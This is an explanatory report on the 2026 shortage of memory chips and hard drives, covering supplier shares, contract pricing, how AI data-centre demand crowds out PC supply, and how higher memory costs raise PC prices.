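# PC prices, sold-out hard drives and Chinese memory in the 2026 chip shortage

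## What memory and storage a PC needs, and how PC makers buy them

The 2026 memory shortage is a worldwide shortfall of memory chips and data storage. It began in late 2025, as companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) bought a growing share of the chips and drives that makers could produce, and by early 2026 it had reached makers of personal computers (PCs). During those months, the Taiwanese PC maker ASUS raised its prices and warned of more rises. *WD and Seagate confirm*, a report on the German technology news site heise, said that the American hard drive makers Western Digital and Seagate had sold all or nearly all of their 2026 output. Nikkei Asia reported that HP, Dell, Acer and ASUS were considering memory chips from Chinese suppliers.

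### The parts in a PC

A PC's memory holds whatever the processor is currently working on, and its storage keeps programs and files when the power is off.

A PC's memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). A DRAM chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to refresh it continually and loses its contents when the power is off. The current standard type in PCs is DDR5, which desktops and some laptops take on plug-in modules. Many thin laptops instead use LPDDR5X, a low-power type common in phones. Manufacturers usually solder it to the main board, so the owner cannot add more later.

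NAND flash also stores data as electric charge, but in insulated cells that keep it for years without power. A solid-state drive (SSD) contains NAND flash chips and a controller chip that manages them. Manufacturers can store three bits in each cell (triple-level cell, or TLC) or four (quad-level cell, or QLC). QLC drives offer more capacity for the money, but they write more slowly and wear out sooner.

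A hard disk drive (HDD) records data on spinning magnetic platters. It is much slower than an SSD but cheaper per terabyte. Most new laptops have only an SSD, but some desktops and external backup drives still use hard drives. TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a story in the Japanese business daily Nikkei, described strong demand for ordinary hard drives from PC makers in China.

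Microsoft requires at least 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory in a Copilot+ PC, its label for machines that can run AI features without a network connection. Many higher-end systems are moving to 32 GB or more, according to *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) by the market research firm IDC. PCs typically have an SSD of half a terabyte or one terabyte. The memory and SSD both count towards the PC's bill of materials, the total cost of the parts in one device.

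### The parts in an AI data centre

An AI data centre uses all of these parts in far larger quantities, as well as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which PCs do without. HBM is a stack of several DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor and has a very wide connection to it, so the processor can read data many times faster than it could from ordinary modules. Analysts call all other DRAM, including the DDR5 in PCs and servers, conventional DRAM.

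AI servers also need a lot of conventional DRAM. Each central processor in a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system has 1.5 terabytes of it, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is enough for more than ninety laptops with 16 GB each, and it doesn't include the HBM attached to the rack's graphics processors.

Data centres store data on both SSDs and hard drives. SSDs hold data that a system must fetch quickly. For example, when an AI model generates an answer, it may save the results of earlier calculations for reuse or look something up in an outside database. *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, attributes growing demand for both TLC and QLC SSDs to this kind of work. Hard drives hold the bulk of the data, including training data and files that a system reads only occasionally. Glenn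 Lockwood, who writes on data-centre storage, calls this "cold/warm capacity". A company that cannot get enough hard drives can put bulk data on QLC SSDs instead, but it will pay more.

The sold-out hard drives are nearline drives, high-capacity models for data centres. They use the same technology as the drive in a home computer but are otherwise very different. Trendfocus' *Solid Nearline Increases Lift Total Capacity Shipments to 290EB in 2Q24* (2024) gives a preliminary count of about 30 million hard drives shipped in the second quarter of 2024, with a combined capacity of 290 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Nearline models made up 13.5 million of the drives and about 240 of the exabytes. The average nearline drive therefore held about 18 terabytes, compared with about 3 terabytes for the average of all other drives.

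The main customers for nearline drives are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. heise also names OpenAI as a buyer.

### Who makes them

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. They took 87% of the world's $192.6 billion in DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Most of the remainder belongs to CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest DRAM maker. Its share rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10% a year later, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and then slipped to 9% in the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce's estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was similar,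 at 9.5%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

The Taiwanese makers Nanya and Winbond have about 3% between them. They concentrate on older manufacturing processes, and much of their business is in DDR4 and DDR3, the predecessors of DDR5, so they are of limited use to a company designing a new laptop.

NAND flash has more suppliers. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron also make it, as do Kioxia of Japan, SanDisk of the United States and YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies), China's largest NAND maker. Some rankings omit YMTC, including TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026), which covers only publicly listed brands. Several companies make both DRAM and NAND flash, but they cannot switch a production line between the two at will because each needs different equipment, as Lockwood points out.

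The table gives the latest shares from Counterpoint, except for Micron's and SanDisk's NAND shares, which are calculated from TrendForce revenue figures reported by 박.

| Maker | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | HBM, Q2 2026 | NAND revenue, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 38% | 33% | 28% |
| SK hynix | 29% | 50% | 19% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | about 14% |
| CXMT | 9% | – | – |
| Kioxia | – | – | 15% |
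| YMTC | – | – | 13% |
| SanDisk | – | – | about 11% |

Shares of revenue understate how much memory some suppliers ship. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, measured the NAND market in both revenue and bits. By bits, YMTC ranks third with 16%, behind Samsung with 24% and SK hynix with 21%. YMTC earns less per bit because it sells fewer of the expensive drives used in servers. Share of bits is more useful to a PC maker looking for supply.

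A large part of the NAND market is unavailable to PC makers because it goes to business and data-centre customers. These customers accounted for 43% of the market in the first quarter of 2026 and are forecast to account for more than 60% by the end of the year, according to Wccftech's *NAND Revenue Explodes 3.5x to a Record $46 Billion*.

Only three companies still make hard drives: Western Digital, Seagate and Toshiba. Recent percentage shares are harder to find than for chips, but Western Digital leads in volume, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Seagate and Western Digital* (2026), an investor analysis, and Tom's Hardware calls Toshiba the smallest. IDC's *Worldwide Hard Disk Drive Market Shares, 2025* (2026) found that Western Digital and Seagate gained revenue share during 2025 while Toshiba lost some.

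Western Digital shipped 215 exabytes in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Western Digital Q2 Revenue Rises 25% to $3B, EPS $2.13, Guides $3.2B*, an earnings summary. The storage analyst Tom Coughlin, whose forecast Horizon Technology cites, expected all makers together to ship about 2,017 exabytes in 2026. Four quarters at Western Digital's late-2025 rate would be roughly 43% of that total, and its share would be somewhat higher if its shipments kept growing. Nearline drives make up roughly 90% of the capacity the industry ships, by 24/7 Wall St.'s figures, which leaves about a tenth for PCs and every other use.

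### Contract prices, spot prices and long-term agreements

Large PC makers negotiate memory prices with chipmakers for a month or a quarter at a time. The negotiated price is called the contract price. The spot price is what a buyer pays for chips that are available immediately, often from a distributor or a trader. Spot prices can change daily. The typical buyers are smaller companies, such as local PC builders and brands that assemble memory modules for shops, but bigger companies also buy at spot prices when they run short. When research firms such as TrendForce forecast a quarterly change in DRAM prices, they generally mean contract prices.

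A quarterly contract sets the price of that quarter's chips but gives the buyer no claim on the next quarter's output. To reserve output for a year or more ahead, a company needs a long-term agreement. Large buyers are signing more of these agreements and so depend less on the spot market, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. Most NAND flash suppliers had already committed half of their 2027 capacity to long-term agreements by December 2026, 박 reports, citing TrendForce.

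Terms vary, but many agreements set a maximum price. TrendForce estimates that such ceilings cover nearly half of the DRAM volume that customers buy, according to Evertiq. Lockwood quotes Khein-Seng Pua, the chief executive of Phison, a Taiwanese company that designs SSD controllers, as saying that chip factories were demanding three years' prepayment, which Pua called unprecedented in the electronics industry. Phison buys NAND flash, so this is a customer's account and may not describe every contract.

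A buyer without an agreement comes last because a chipmaker's output for the coming quarter is more or less fixed. In an invented example, a chipmaker can ship 100 units of DRAM, and long-term agreements commit 50 of them before the quarter begins. Cloud companies ask for 30 more on ordinary quarterly contracts and accept the asking price. That leaves 20 for PC makers, phone makers and everyone else, who want 35. The chipmaker shares these out among its customers, which the trade calls allocation, and has a strong incentive to favour those who order and pay the most. A small PC maker may receive nothing on contract and have to try the spot market, where other buyers who went short are also bidding.

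North American cloud companies signed multi-year agreements for DRAM and then ordered more server modules, Evertiq reports, so in 2026 they were also competing for output that no agreement had reserved. In February, TrendForce said that cloud companies were putting supply first and would pay more for it, so other customers had to match them to keep an allocation, I-Connect007 reported. Hard drive makers also supply customers with agreements first. Seagate's finance chief, Gianluca Romano, told analysts that only unplanned extra output would go to the open market.

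PC makers could in principle sign long-term agreements of their own, and the largest device companies do something similar. IDC wrote that Apple and Samsung can secure memory for their phones 12 to 24 months in advance because of their cash reserves and supply contracts. But an agreement usually binds the buyer too. A company that reserves two years of chips and then sells fewer laptops than planned may have to pay for memory it cannot use, a serious risk for a business with thin profit margins.

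Large PC makers have an advantage even without such a contract. IDC expected the biggest ones to take market share from smaller ones during the shortage, because they had parts in stock and more bargaining power with suppliers. It expected small local brands and people who build their own PCs, many of them gamers, to be hit hardest.

Changing suppliers is also slow. Before a PC maker uses a new company's memory in a product, it tests whether the chips work reliably with the product's processor and board, a process called qualification. A PC maker that has qualified only Samsung and Micron memory for a laptop can't quickly switch to another company's chips when supplies run short.

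### Why cost changes reach PC makers late

PC makers keep several weeks of parts in stock so that a late delivery doesn't stop the assembly line. This stock also delays the effect of a price change. Suppose a company holds eight weeks of DRAM and the contract price rises on 1 January. If it uses its oldest chips first, the machines it builds until late February will still contain memory bought at the old price. Assembly, shipping and storage might add another month or more, so the first laptops with the more expensive memory would go on sale around April.

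A PC maker can lengthen the delay by buying chips early when it expects prices to rise, if suppliers will sell it the extra chips. It can also raise its own prices before the costlier parts arrive, because it knows what the next batch will cost. Retailers and distributors also stock up on finished PCs before an expected price rise. IDC saw them doing this in late 2025, and expected PC shipments that quarter to be higher than it had forecast in November.

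## Why AI data centres left less memory for PCs

The same few companies make the DRAM for laptops and AI servers. They make both on wafers, discs of silicon that they cut into chips, and a factory can process only a limited number of wafers a month. In 2025 and 2026, cloud companies ordered far more memory than these manufacturers had planned for. The manufacturers used more of their wafers for the products cloud companies wanted, which left PC makers competing for the rest.

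### Little spare capacity after the last glut

The memory business swings between shortage and glut, and the last glut was severe. PC and phone sales fell in 2022, when the pandemic buying spree ended. Device makers ordered less memory while they used up their stock, and memory prices collapsed. In 2023 SK hynix, Micron and Samsung's chip division all lost money. All three cut production, and SK hynix and Micron also sharply cut spending on buildings and equipment.

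DRAM had not generated much spare cash over the longer run either. TechInsights expects the three companies to generate about $300 billion in free cash flow (the cash left after investment) from DRAM in 2026, about 65% more than in the whole previous decade. That puts the decade's total at about $180 billion, or an average of $6 billion a year for each company. In 2022, Micron budgeted about $15 billion for one new DRAM factory in Boise, Idaho. That record gives the companies good reason to wait for proof that a boom will last before building more factories.

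Memory makers could still increase output from their existing factories by moving to newer manufacturing processes, which fit more bits on each wafer. In December 2025 IDC expected this and other improvements to raise DRAM supply by 16% and NAND supply by 17% in 2026, both below the historical norm.

### What the cloud companies ordered

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that the big cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 98% in 2026, with DRAM and NAND flash making up 47% of the total. Higher prices explain much of that growth. In another forecast the same month, TrendForce (2026) expected AI server shipments to rise by nearly 31%, so spending is a poor guide to how many more chips the cloud companies took.

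The kind of memory cloud companies wanted also changed. Training a large AI model depends mainly on AI processors and their HBM. When people use the model, especially as an agent that carries out tasks in several steps, much of the work runs on ordinary server processors. Cloud companies therefore began to buy more general-purpose servers, according to *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), from TrendForce's memory-price service DRAMeXchange. Those servers take DDR5 modules in a wide range of sizes, so cloud companies competed more directly with PC makers.

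DRAMeXchange reported that a shortage of server processors slowed the assembly of new servers in the second quarter of 2026, and unused DRAM built up at American cloud companies. The companies kept buying because they expected server memory to run short in 2027.

PC makers also used up DRAM by shipping more machines than expected in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). By February, even large PC makers with guaranteed allocations had shrinking stocks.

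### Why HBM uses so much of a wafer

A gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) attributes this ratio to a Micron executive, citing an earlier news report. HBM also costs roughly three times as much to manufacture, according to TechInsights.

The chip's design explains part of the difference. The layers of an HBM stack exchange data through thousands of tiny vertical connections that run through the silicon. These connections and the circuits around them take up space that could hold memory cells, so each wafer yields fewer gigabytes. The manufacturer then has to thin, stack and bond the chips, and one bad chip or faulty bond can ruin a whole stack.

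Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra processor, for example, has 288 GB of HBM. At three gigabytes of DDR5 for each gigabyte of HBM, the same wafer capacity could have produced 864 GB of DDR5, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each. A rack with 72 of these processors takes up the capacity needed to make memory for almost 3,900 laptops. This is an upper limit on what PC buyers lost, because memory makers would have sold some of that DDR5 to server companies.

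The ratio applies to gigabytes, not wafers. If a maker with 100 wafers of DDR5 moves ten of them to HBM, its DDR5 output falls by 10%. The ten wafers yield only as many gigabytes of HBM as 3.3 wafers would of DDR5, so the maker's total output in gigabytes falls by nearly 7%. Rojas overstates the loss by writing that moving capacity to AI memory removes three times that capacity from the supply for PCs and other devices.

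### Why server DDR5 mattered as much

IDC described the competition for wafers between HBM and the memory in phones and laptops as a "zero-sum game". That was a fair description of late 2025, but HBM explains less of what happened next, because ordinary server memory became so profitable. The current generation of HBM had once cost four to five times as much as server DDR5. According to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, TrendForce expected that ratio to fall to one to two times by the end of 2026, and some makers were already moving capacity back to DDR5. TechInsights later found the two selling at nearly the same price. Because HBM is much more expensive to make, a wafer of DDR5 could then earn more than a wafer of HBM.

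PC makers gained little from this, since the extra DDR5 mostly went into servers. Each gigabyte used in a server leaves roughly one less for PCs, and a 64 GB server module contains as much memory as four 16 GB laptops. In the second quarter of 2026, suppliers reduced shipments to PC makers even though demand for PCs had weakened, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). PC makers that received only part of their order had to buy the rest at higher prices, from chipmakers or companies that assemble modules.

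The chipmakers kept to the volumes they had agreed with PC makers for 2026. But their continuing move to server products could reduce the supply of PC DRAM in 2027, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese report on TrendForce's October forecast. PC makers were buying heavily in the fourth quarter to prepare for this.

### The same squeeze in NAND flash

The NAND shortage began partly because of a shortage of hard drives. TrendForce's *4Q25 Memory Price Forecast* (September 2025) reported that data centres were placing urgent orders for SSDs instead. Demand from companies running AI models then grew faster than suppliers had expected.

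In early 2026, DRAM was so profitable that companies that made both DRAM and NAND moved parts of their NAND production lines to DRAM, even though their NAND orders far exceeded what they could produce, TrendForce wrote in February. Normally, they would have responded to that demand by producing more NAND. Converting a line is slow and expensive, and reversing the change is just as slow. The move left process upgrades as the only way to increase NAND output in the short term.

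Data-centre SSDs affect supply because of their large capacity. They have no equivalent of HBM's three-to-one penalty, and can even use less silicon per terabyte than a laptop's SSD, because many are QLC drives, which store four bits in each cell instead of the three in TLC flash. In July 2025 Kioxia announced a QLC drive that holds about 245 terabytes. Leaving aside spare capacity, it uses as many memory cells as about 184 terabytes of TLC flash, enough for more than 180 laptops with one terabyte each.

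TrendForce expected demand for data-centre SSDs, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80% in 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). IDC forecast 17% growth in supply, so PC makers can receive less flash even while total output rises. For example, if the industry made 100 units of NAND in 2025 and data-centre SSDs took 30 of them (an invented share), it would make 117 units in 2026. If data-centre demand were fully met, those SSDs would take 54 units, and the supply left for everyone else would fall from 70 units to 63.

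PC makers responded by buying early and fitting smaller SSDs. By the third quarter, many had stockpiled so much that they resisted further price rises, and suppliers became more willing to negotiate, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). That eased the pressure on laptop SSDs somewhat, but data-centre drives remained scarce.

The two shortages also made each other worse. Many SSDs use a small amount of DRAM to keep track of where data is stored. Some SSD makers ran short of DRAM in the third quarter and could not build enough of their smaller, faster data-centre drives. Han (2026) reported in *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* that their orders also raised the price of older types of DRAM.

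### Why the makers could not simply build more

Before a new factory can make memory, its owner has to build it, fit out the cleanroom (the dust-free hall where chips are made), install the machines and get an acceptable share of the chips to work. Micron broke ground on its Boise factory in September 2022. In December 2025 it expected the factory's first wafers in mid-2027, almost five years after breaking ground.

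In 2026, DRAM makers had to rely mainly on newer processes to increase output. They could add only a few wafers by running existing lines more efficiently, according to DRAMeXchange's June report. The consulting firm Deloitte, which Rojas cites, does not expect meaningful new capacity until 2029 or 2030. But TrendForce's July *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) says that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were all expanding and bringing new factories online. Both views can be right if the first of these factories start small, as new factories usually do. For data-centre SSDs, TrendForce thought significant expansion unlikely before late 2027 or 2028.

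Smaller makers are also adding capacity. The Taiwanese company PSMC has licensed process technology from Micron and plans to expand, but its own DRAM brought in only $43 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $37 billion for Samsung. IDC expected Chinese suppliers to help somewhat, but not enough to change the course of the shortage.

New factories will not help PC makers much if other customers have already reserved the output. In December 2026, IDC estimated that AI customers had secured about half of memory capacity. TrendForce found that price ceilings in long-term agreements cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, though this is a different measure and includes other buyers. PC sales would not rebound even if demand for AI cooled, according to *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026), a report on IDC's forecast.

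### How far contract prices rose

The table shows TrendForce's figures for quarter-on-quarter changes in average contract prices. The first forecasts for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) and DRAMeXchange's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026). The final figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 comes from TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). Evertiq and 蘇 both report the forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026. A dash means these releases give no figure.

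| Quarter | Conventional DRAM, first forecast | Conventional DRAM, revised forecast | Conventional DRAM, final figure | NAND flash, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13% | 18–23% | 45–50% | – |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60% | 90–95% | 93–98% | 33–38%, revised to 55–60% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | – | – | 70–75% |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | – | – | 10–15% |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | – | – | 15–20% |

On 5 January, TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices would rise by 55–60% in the first quarter. It raised the forecast to 90–95% on 2 February, after finding that cloud companies, server makers and PC makers were all short of DRAM. It expected PC memory prices to at least double in that quarter and data-centre SSD prices to rise by 53–58%.

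The increases became smaller in the second half of the year, but each came on top of the earlier ones. Using final figures where available and the middle of each range otherwise, conventional DRAM cost about six times as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. NAND flash cost about 3.6 times as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the same quarter of 2025.

These totals may be too low, because they include forecasts, and other reports point to steeper rises in the same quarters. In July, Li (2026) wrote in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* that suppliers had signalled third-quarter increases of around 30%, about twice TrendForce's forecast. In October, the Chinese news item *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (Eastmoney, 2026) said TrendForce had cited reports of DRAM price rises of about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third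 and 20% in the fourth. At those rates, the total increase would be almost ninefold. However, the reports may cover a different mix of products, and on 1 December TrendForce still expected a rise of 10–15% in the fourth quarter, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026).

News stories in November often illustrated the shortage with the price of a basic DRAM chip, which was $27.50 in October 2026. Rojas credits the figure to DRAMeXchange, so it comes from TrendForce's price survey. It is the average price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, which holds one gigabyte. The price was $26 in September, and shortly before that Sozinov had reported $25 in *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago*. Rojas does not say whether the $27.50 figure is a contract or a spot price, but the steady monthly increases suggest a contract price.

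The DDR4 figure is a poor guide to the cost of memory in a new laptop, which normally uses DDR5 or LPDDR5X. DDR4 also has a separate shortage, because the big makers are phasing it out and the Taiwanese makers cannot fully replace their output. The chip's price rose in October for the nineteenth month in a row, so the increases began in April 2025, months before the wider shortage.

### Did chipmakers hold back supply?

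Some critics blame the chipmakers more than AI. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) argue that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron diverted memory away from consumers, and that they are using bigger and longer agreements with fewer customers to prevent the price falls that used to follow every boom. Their article for the PC hardware site GamersNexus, *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found that the average shop price of a 32 GB DDR5 kit had risen 363% in a year. People also have reason to be suspicious because Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States in the 2000s to fixing DRAM prices.

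Memory makers certainly favoured the customers who paid most. TrendForce's *2026 Memory Price Forecast* (2025) named "profit-first supplier strategies" as a cause of the coming price rises. It is harder to establish whether the makers also produced less memory than they could have.

There is some evidence that memory makers limited output. In December 2025 TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) described suppliers as keeping "strict output control". TrendForce also reported that NAND makers kept prices up in the second quarter of 2026 by limiting the supply of SSDs for PCs, and in the third quarter it referred to production cuts in DRAM for consumer electronics. But a company can cut one product to make more of another. A maker that stops producing DDR4 and uses the wafers for server memory hurts DDR4 buyers without lowering its total output.

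Total DRAM output appears to have grown. TrendForce reported in December 2026 that shipments were still increasing as makers added capacity and moved to newer processes. Makers' DRAM stocks were extremely low in the second quarter, so they were not piling up unsold chips. TrendForce said in August that Nvidia, whose processors use much of the world's HBM, had reduced the amount of HBM in a future processor, Rubin Ultra. Tight DRAM supply was one reason, and uncertainty over when the next generation of HBM would pass its tests was another. A maker holding back supply only to raise prices for PC buyers would have had no reason to leave Nvidia short.

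Their spending is more open to criticism. TechInsights expects the three companies to make about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, and to have about $1.3 trillion in free cash flow. They could afford to invest far more than they plan to. Factories take so long to build that extra investment could have done little for supply in 2026, but it could increase supply towards the end of the decade. The companies may be limiting investment to keep prices high or because they fear another year like 2023, and the cash-flow figures fit both explanations.

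## How a rise in memory cost becomes a rise in PC price

Memory is only one part of a PC, so a PC's price rises by a much smaller percentage than the price of its memory. The difference depends on memory's share of the parts cost and on how much of the extra cost the PC maker and the shop pass on to the buyer.

### The pass-through rule

Suppose memory makes up a share s of the total cost of a PC's parts, and its price is multiplied by m. If the other parts' prices stay the same, the total rises by s(m − 1). For example, if memory is 15% of the total and its price triples, the total rises by 15% × 2, or 30%. "Memory" here includes the SSD, as in most published figures.

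The table applies this to a laptop that sells for $1,000 and contains an assumed $700 worth of parts, though the real figure varies by model. The other $300 covers assembly, shipping, warranty repairs, other expenses, and the profits of the maker and the shop.

| | Before | Only the extra cost passed on | Margins kept in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and SSD | $105 | $315 | $315 |
| Other parts | $595 | $595 | $595 |
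| Everything else, including profit | $300 | $300 | $390 |
| Retail price | $1,000 | $1,210 | $1,300 |
| Rise in retail price | – | 21% | 30% |

If the maker and the shop pass on only the extra $210, the price rises by 21%. They still have $300 to cover everything else, but that is now 25% of the price instead of 30%. To keep it at 30%, they have to charge another $90, which raises the retail price by the same percentage as the cost of the parts. Some of their expenses grow with the price, such as card fees and the interest on money tied up in stock, so not all of the $90 would be extra profit.

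### What the published shares imply

Research firms and PC makers usually publish memory's share of the parts cost rather than its cost in dollars. The rule can also be used in reverse, to calculate cost increases from these shares. If the share rises from a to b and the cost of the other parts doesn't change, the total parts cost is multiplied by (1 − a)/(1 − b). For example, if the share doubles from 15% to 30%, the parts cost has risen by 21%, since 0.85/0.70 is 1.21. The memory costs about 2.4 times as much as before, even though its share has only doubled, because the total has grown too.

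TrendForce uses the example of a mainstream notebook that sold for $900 in the first quarter of 2025. In March 2026, TrendForce's *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* (2026) estimated that the processor, DRAM and SSD would together rise from about 45% of the notebook's parts cost to about 58% in a year. Their share had reached 68% by the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Improved CPU Supply Narrows 2026 Global Notebook Shipment Decline to 9.4%* (2026).

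HP's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) put memory at 15–18% of the cost of a typical PC. A year later, HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, said that memory and storage together were closer to 40%, according to Alspach's *HP's AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates* (2026). Arnold Su, a vice-president at ASUS India, gave the highest figure, nearly 50%, in Business Standard's *Memory chips now account for nearly 50% of total device cost* (2026).

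| Source | Parts counted | Share of parts cost | Period | Implied rise in parts cost | Retail rise needed to keep margins, by TrendForce's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | DRAM, SSD | 15% to over 30% | To Q1 2026 | Over 21% | Over 30% |
| TrendForce | Processor, DRAM, SSD | 45% to 58% | Q1 2025 to Q1 2026 | 31% | Nearly 40% |
| TrendForce | Processor, DRAM, SSD | 45% to 68% | Q1 2025 to Q3 2026 | 72% | About 80% |
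| HP | Memory, storage | 15–18% to about 40% | Late 2025 to August–October 2026 | 37–42% | – |
| ASUS India | Memory, perhaps storage | 10–15% to nearly 50% | Mid-2024 to August 2026 | 70–80% | – |

TrendForce's retail price estimates are higher than its cost shares imply. A company that keeps its percentage margin constant needs to raise prices only by the same percentage as its parts costs rise, which would be 31% in the first quarter of 2026 and 72% in the third. Rounding explains some of the difference, but even the most favourable rounding of the 45% and 58% shares raises the first-quarter figure to only about 34%.

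Higher prices for other laptop parts may explain the rest. In January TrendForce reported that circuit boards, batteries and power-management chips were also becoming more expensive. If the cost of everything except the processor, DRAM and SSD had risen by 5–7%, the total parts cost would have risen by about as much as TrendForce's retail estimates in both quarters.

These estimates describe the prices that brands and shops would have to charge to protect their margins, and buyers may have paid less. An 80% rise would raise the price of the $900 notebook to $1,620. If parts made up 70% of the original price and sellers passed on only the extra cost implied by the shares, the notebook would sell for about $1,350.

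### How much dearer processors added

Processor prices were also rising. TrendForce reported that by March 2026 Intel had raised the prices of some entry-level and older notebook processors by more than 15% and was planning increases for its better models.

Processors usually account for 15–30% of a notebook's parts cost. In TrendForce's $900 example, the share is about 30%, which is the 45% minus DRAM and the SSD. A 15% increase in processor prices would therefore add about 4.5% to the total parts cost. That leaves about 26 of the 31 percentage points for DRAM and the SSD, which would have to cost about 2.8 times as much as before. Memory was clearly the main cause of the increase, at least up to the first quarter. The 68% figure for the third quarter isn't broken down by part.

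The processor shortage also made cheap laptops harder to build. Chip factories were giving priority to processors for AI and other heavy computing, which left fewer entry-level notebook chips. Large brands could still get steady supplies and better prices from Intel because they bought so much. Smaller brands had less secure supplies and prices, and some turned to AMD until its entry-level chips also began to run short. Supply improved from the second quarter, but in September TrendForce still listed higher processor costs as one of the pressures on notebook brands.

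### What ASUS India's figure measures

Su said that memory chips had risen from roughly 10–15% of "total device cost" to nearly 50% in two years. The article's subheading gives the earlier figure as a share of device prices rather than cost. If memory were half the retail price, it would be about 60% of the parts cost of a laptop like the one in the $1,000 example. The body of the article refers to cost, and a share of parts cost is the more plausible reading.

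Su did not specify whether the figure includes SSDs, a detail that is easily lost. For example, HP's then chief executive, Enrique Lores, attributed the 15–18% to "memory costs" in November 2025, but Parkhill said in HP's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the same range covered memory and storage.

If the other parts' cost did not change, Su's shares imply that memory cost 5.7 to 9 times as much as two years earlier. According to TrendForce, DRAM contract prices in the third quarter of 2026 were a little over five times as high as a year before, which is close to the lower end of that range. NAND flash prices rose less, so including SSDs should lower the multiple.

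ASUS had described a similar jump in March. Jose Liao, who runs its systems business, said a 32 GB memory module that sold for just over NT$3,000 in 2025 could cost nearly NT$20,000 in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *ASUS Reportedly Warns PC Prices Could Jump 25–30% in 2Q* (2026). Nearly 50% is therefore believable for a laptop whose maker buys its DRAM at current prices. It is probably too high an average for all PCs on sale in August, because many contained memory bought earlier.

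HP's 40% is a better guide to what a large maker was paying, since it covers the company's own PCs in a single quarter. However, HP's mix of PCs had changed from a year before. It had begun to offer models with less memory, which lowered the share, but AI PCs, which usually need more memory, had raised it by growing from just over 30% of shipments to nearly 60%. HP will not update the figure, according to *HP Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026).

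### How older stock delays the increase

The rule uses the price a maker paid for the memory in a particular PC, which may be months out of date. If a maker takes half its memory from old stock and half from new deliveries at three times the old price, its average memory cost only doubles. In the $1,000 example, the parts cost would rise by 15% instead of 30%.

HP's results show the delay. In November 2025 Lores expected existing stock and other savings to offset higher memory costs until the end of April 2026. In February Parkhill said that memory costs had roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, but most of this increase still lay ahead. The PC division's operating margin, its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, was 5.0% in the quarter ending in January.

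The margin then rose to 5.2% in the quarter to April, according to HP's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Parkhill credited older, cheaper stock, price rises, changes to products and cheaper components. But she warned that the benefit from the old stock was shrinking and that margins would be lowest in the quarter to October. The margin in that quarter was 3.0%, according to TechPowerUp's copy of HP's press release, *HP Inc. Reports Fiscal 2026 Full Year and Fourth Quarter Results*.

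HP also had long-term agreements that covered its memory needs for the year to October 2026. In February, an analyst asked whether the agreements fixed the price as well as the volume. Ketan Patel, the head of HP's PC business, replied only that they protected HP's supply, so HP may still have had to pay the new price.

Price rises also take time. HP raised prices at different speeds for different customers, countries and sales channels. In September TrendForce wrote that notebook brands were still using cheaper stock to soften the increase, and that as this stock ran out, the prices of new products would more fully reflect current component prices.

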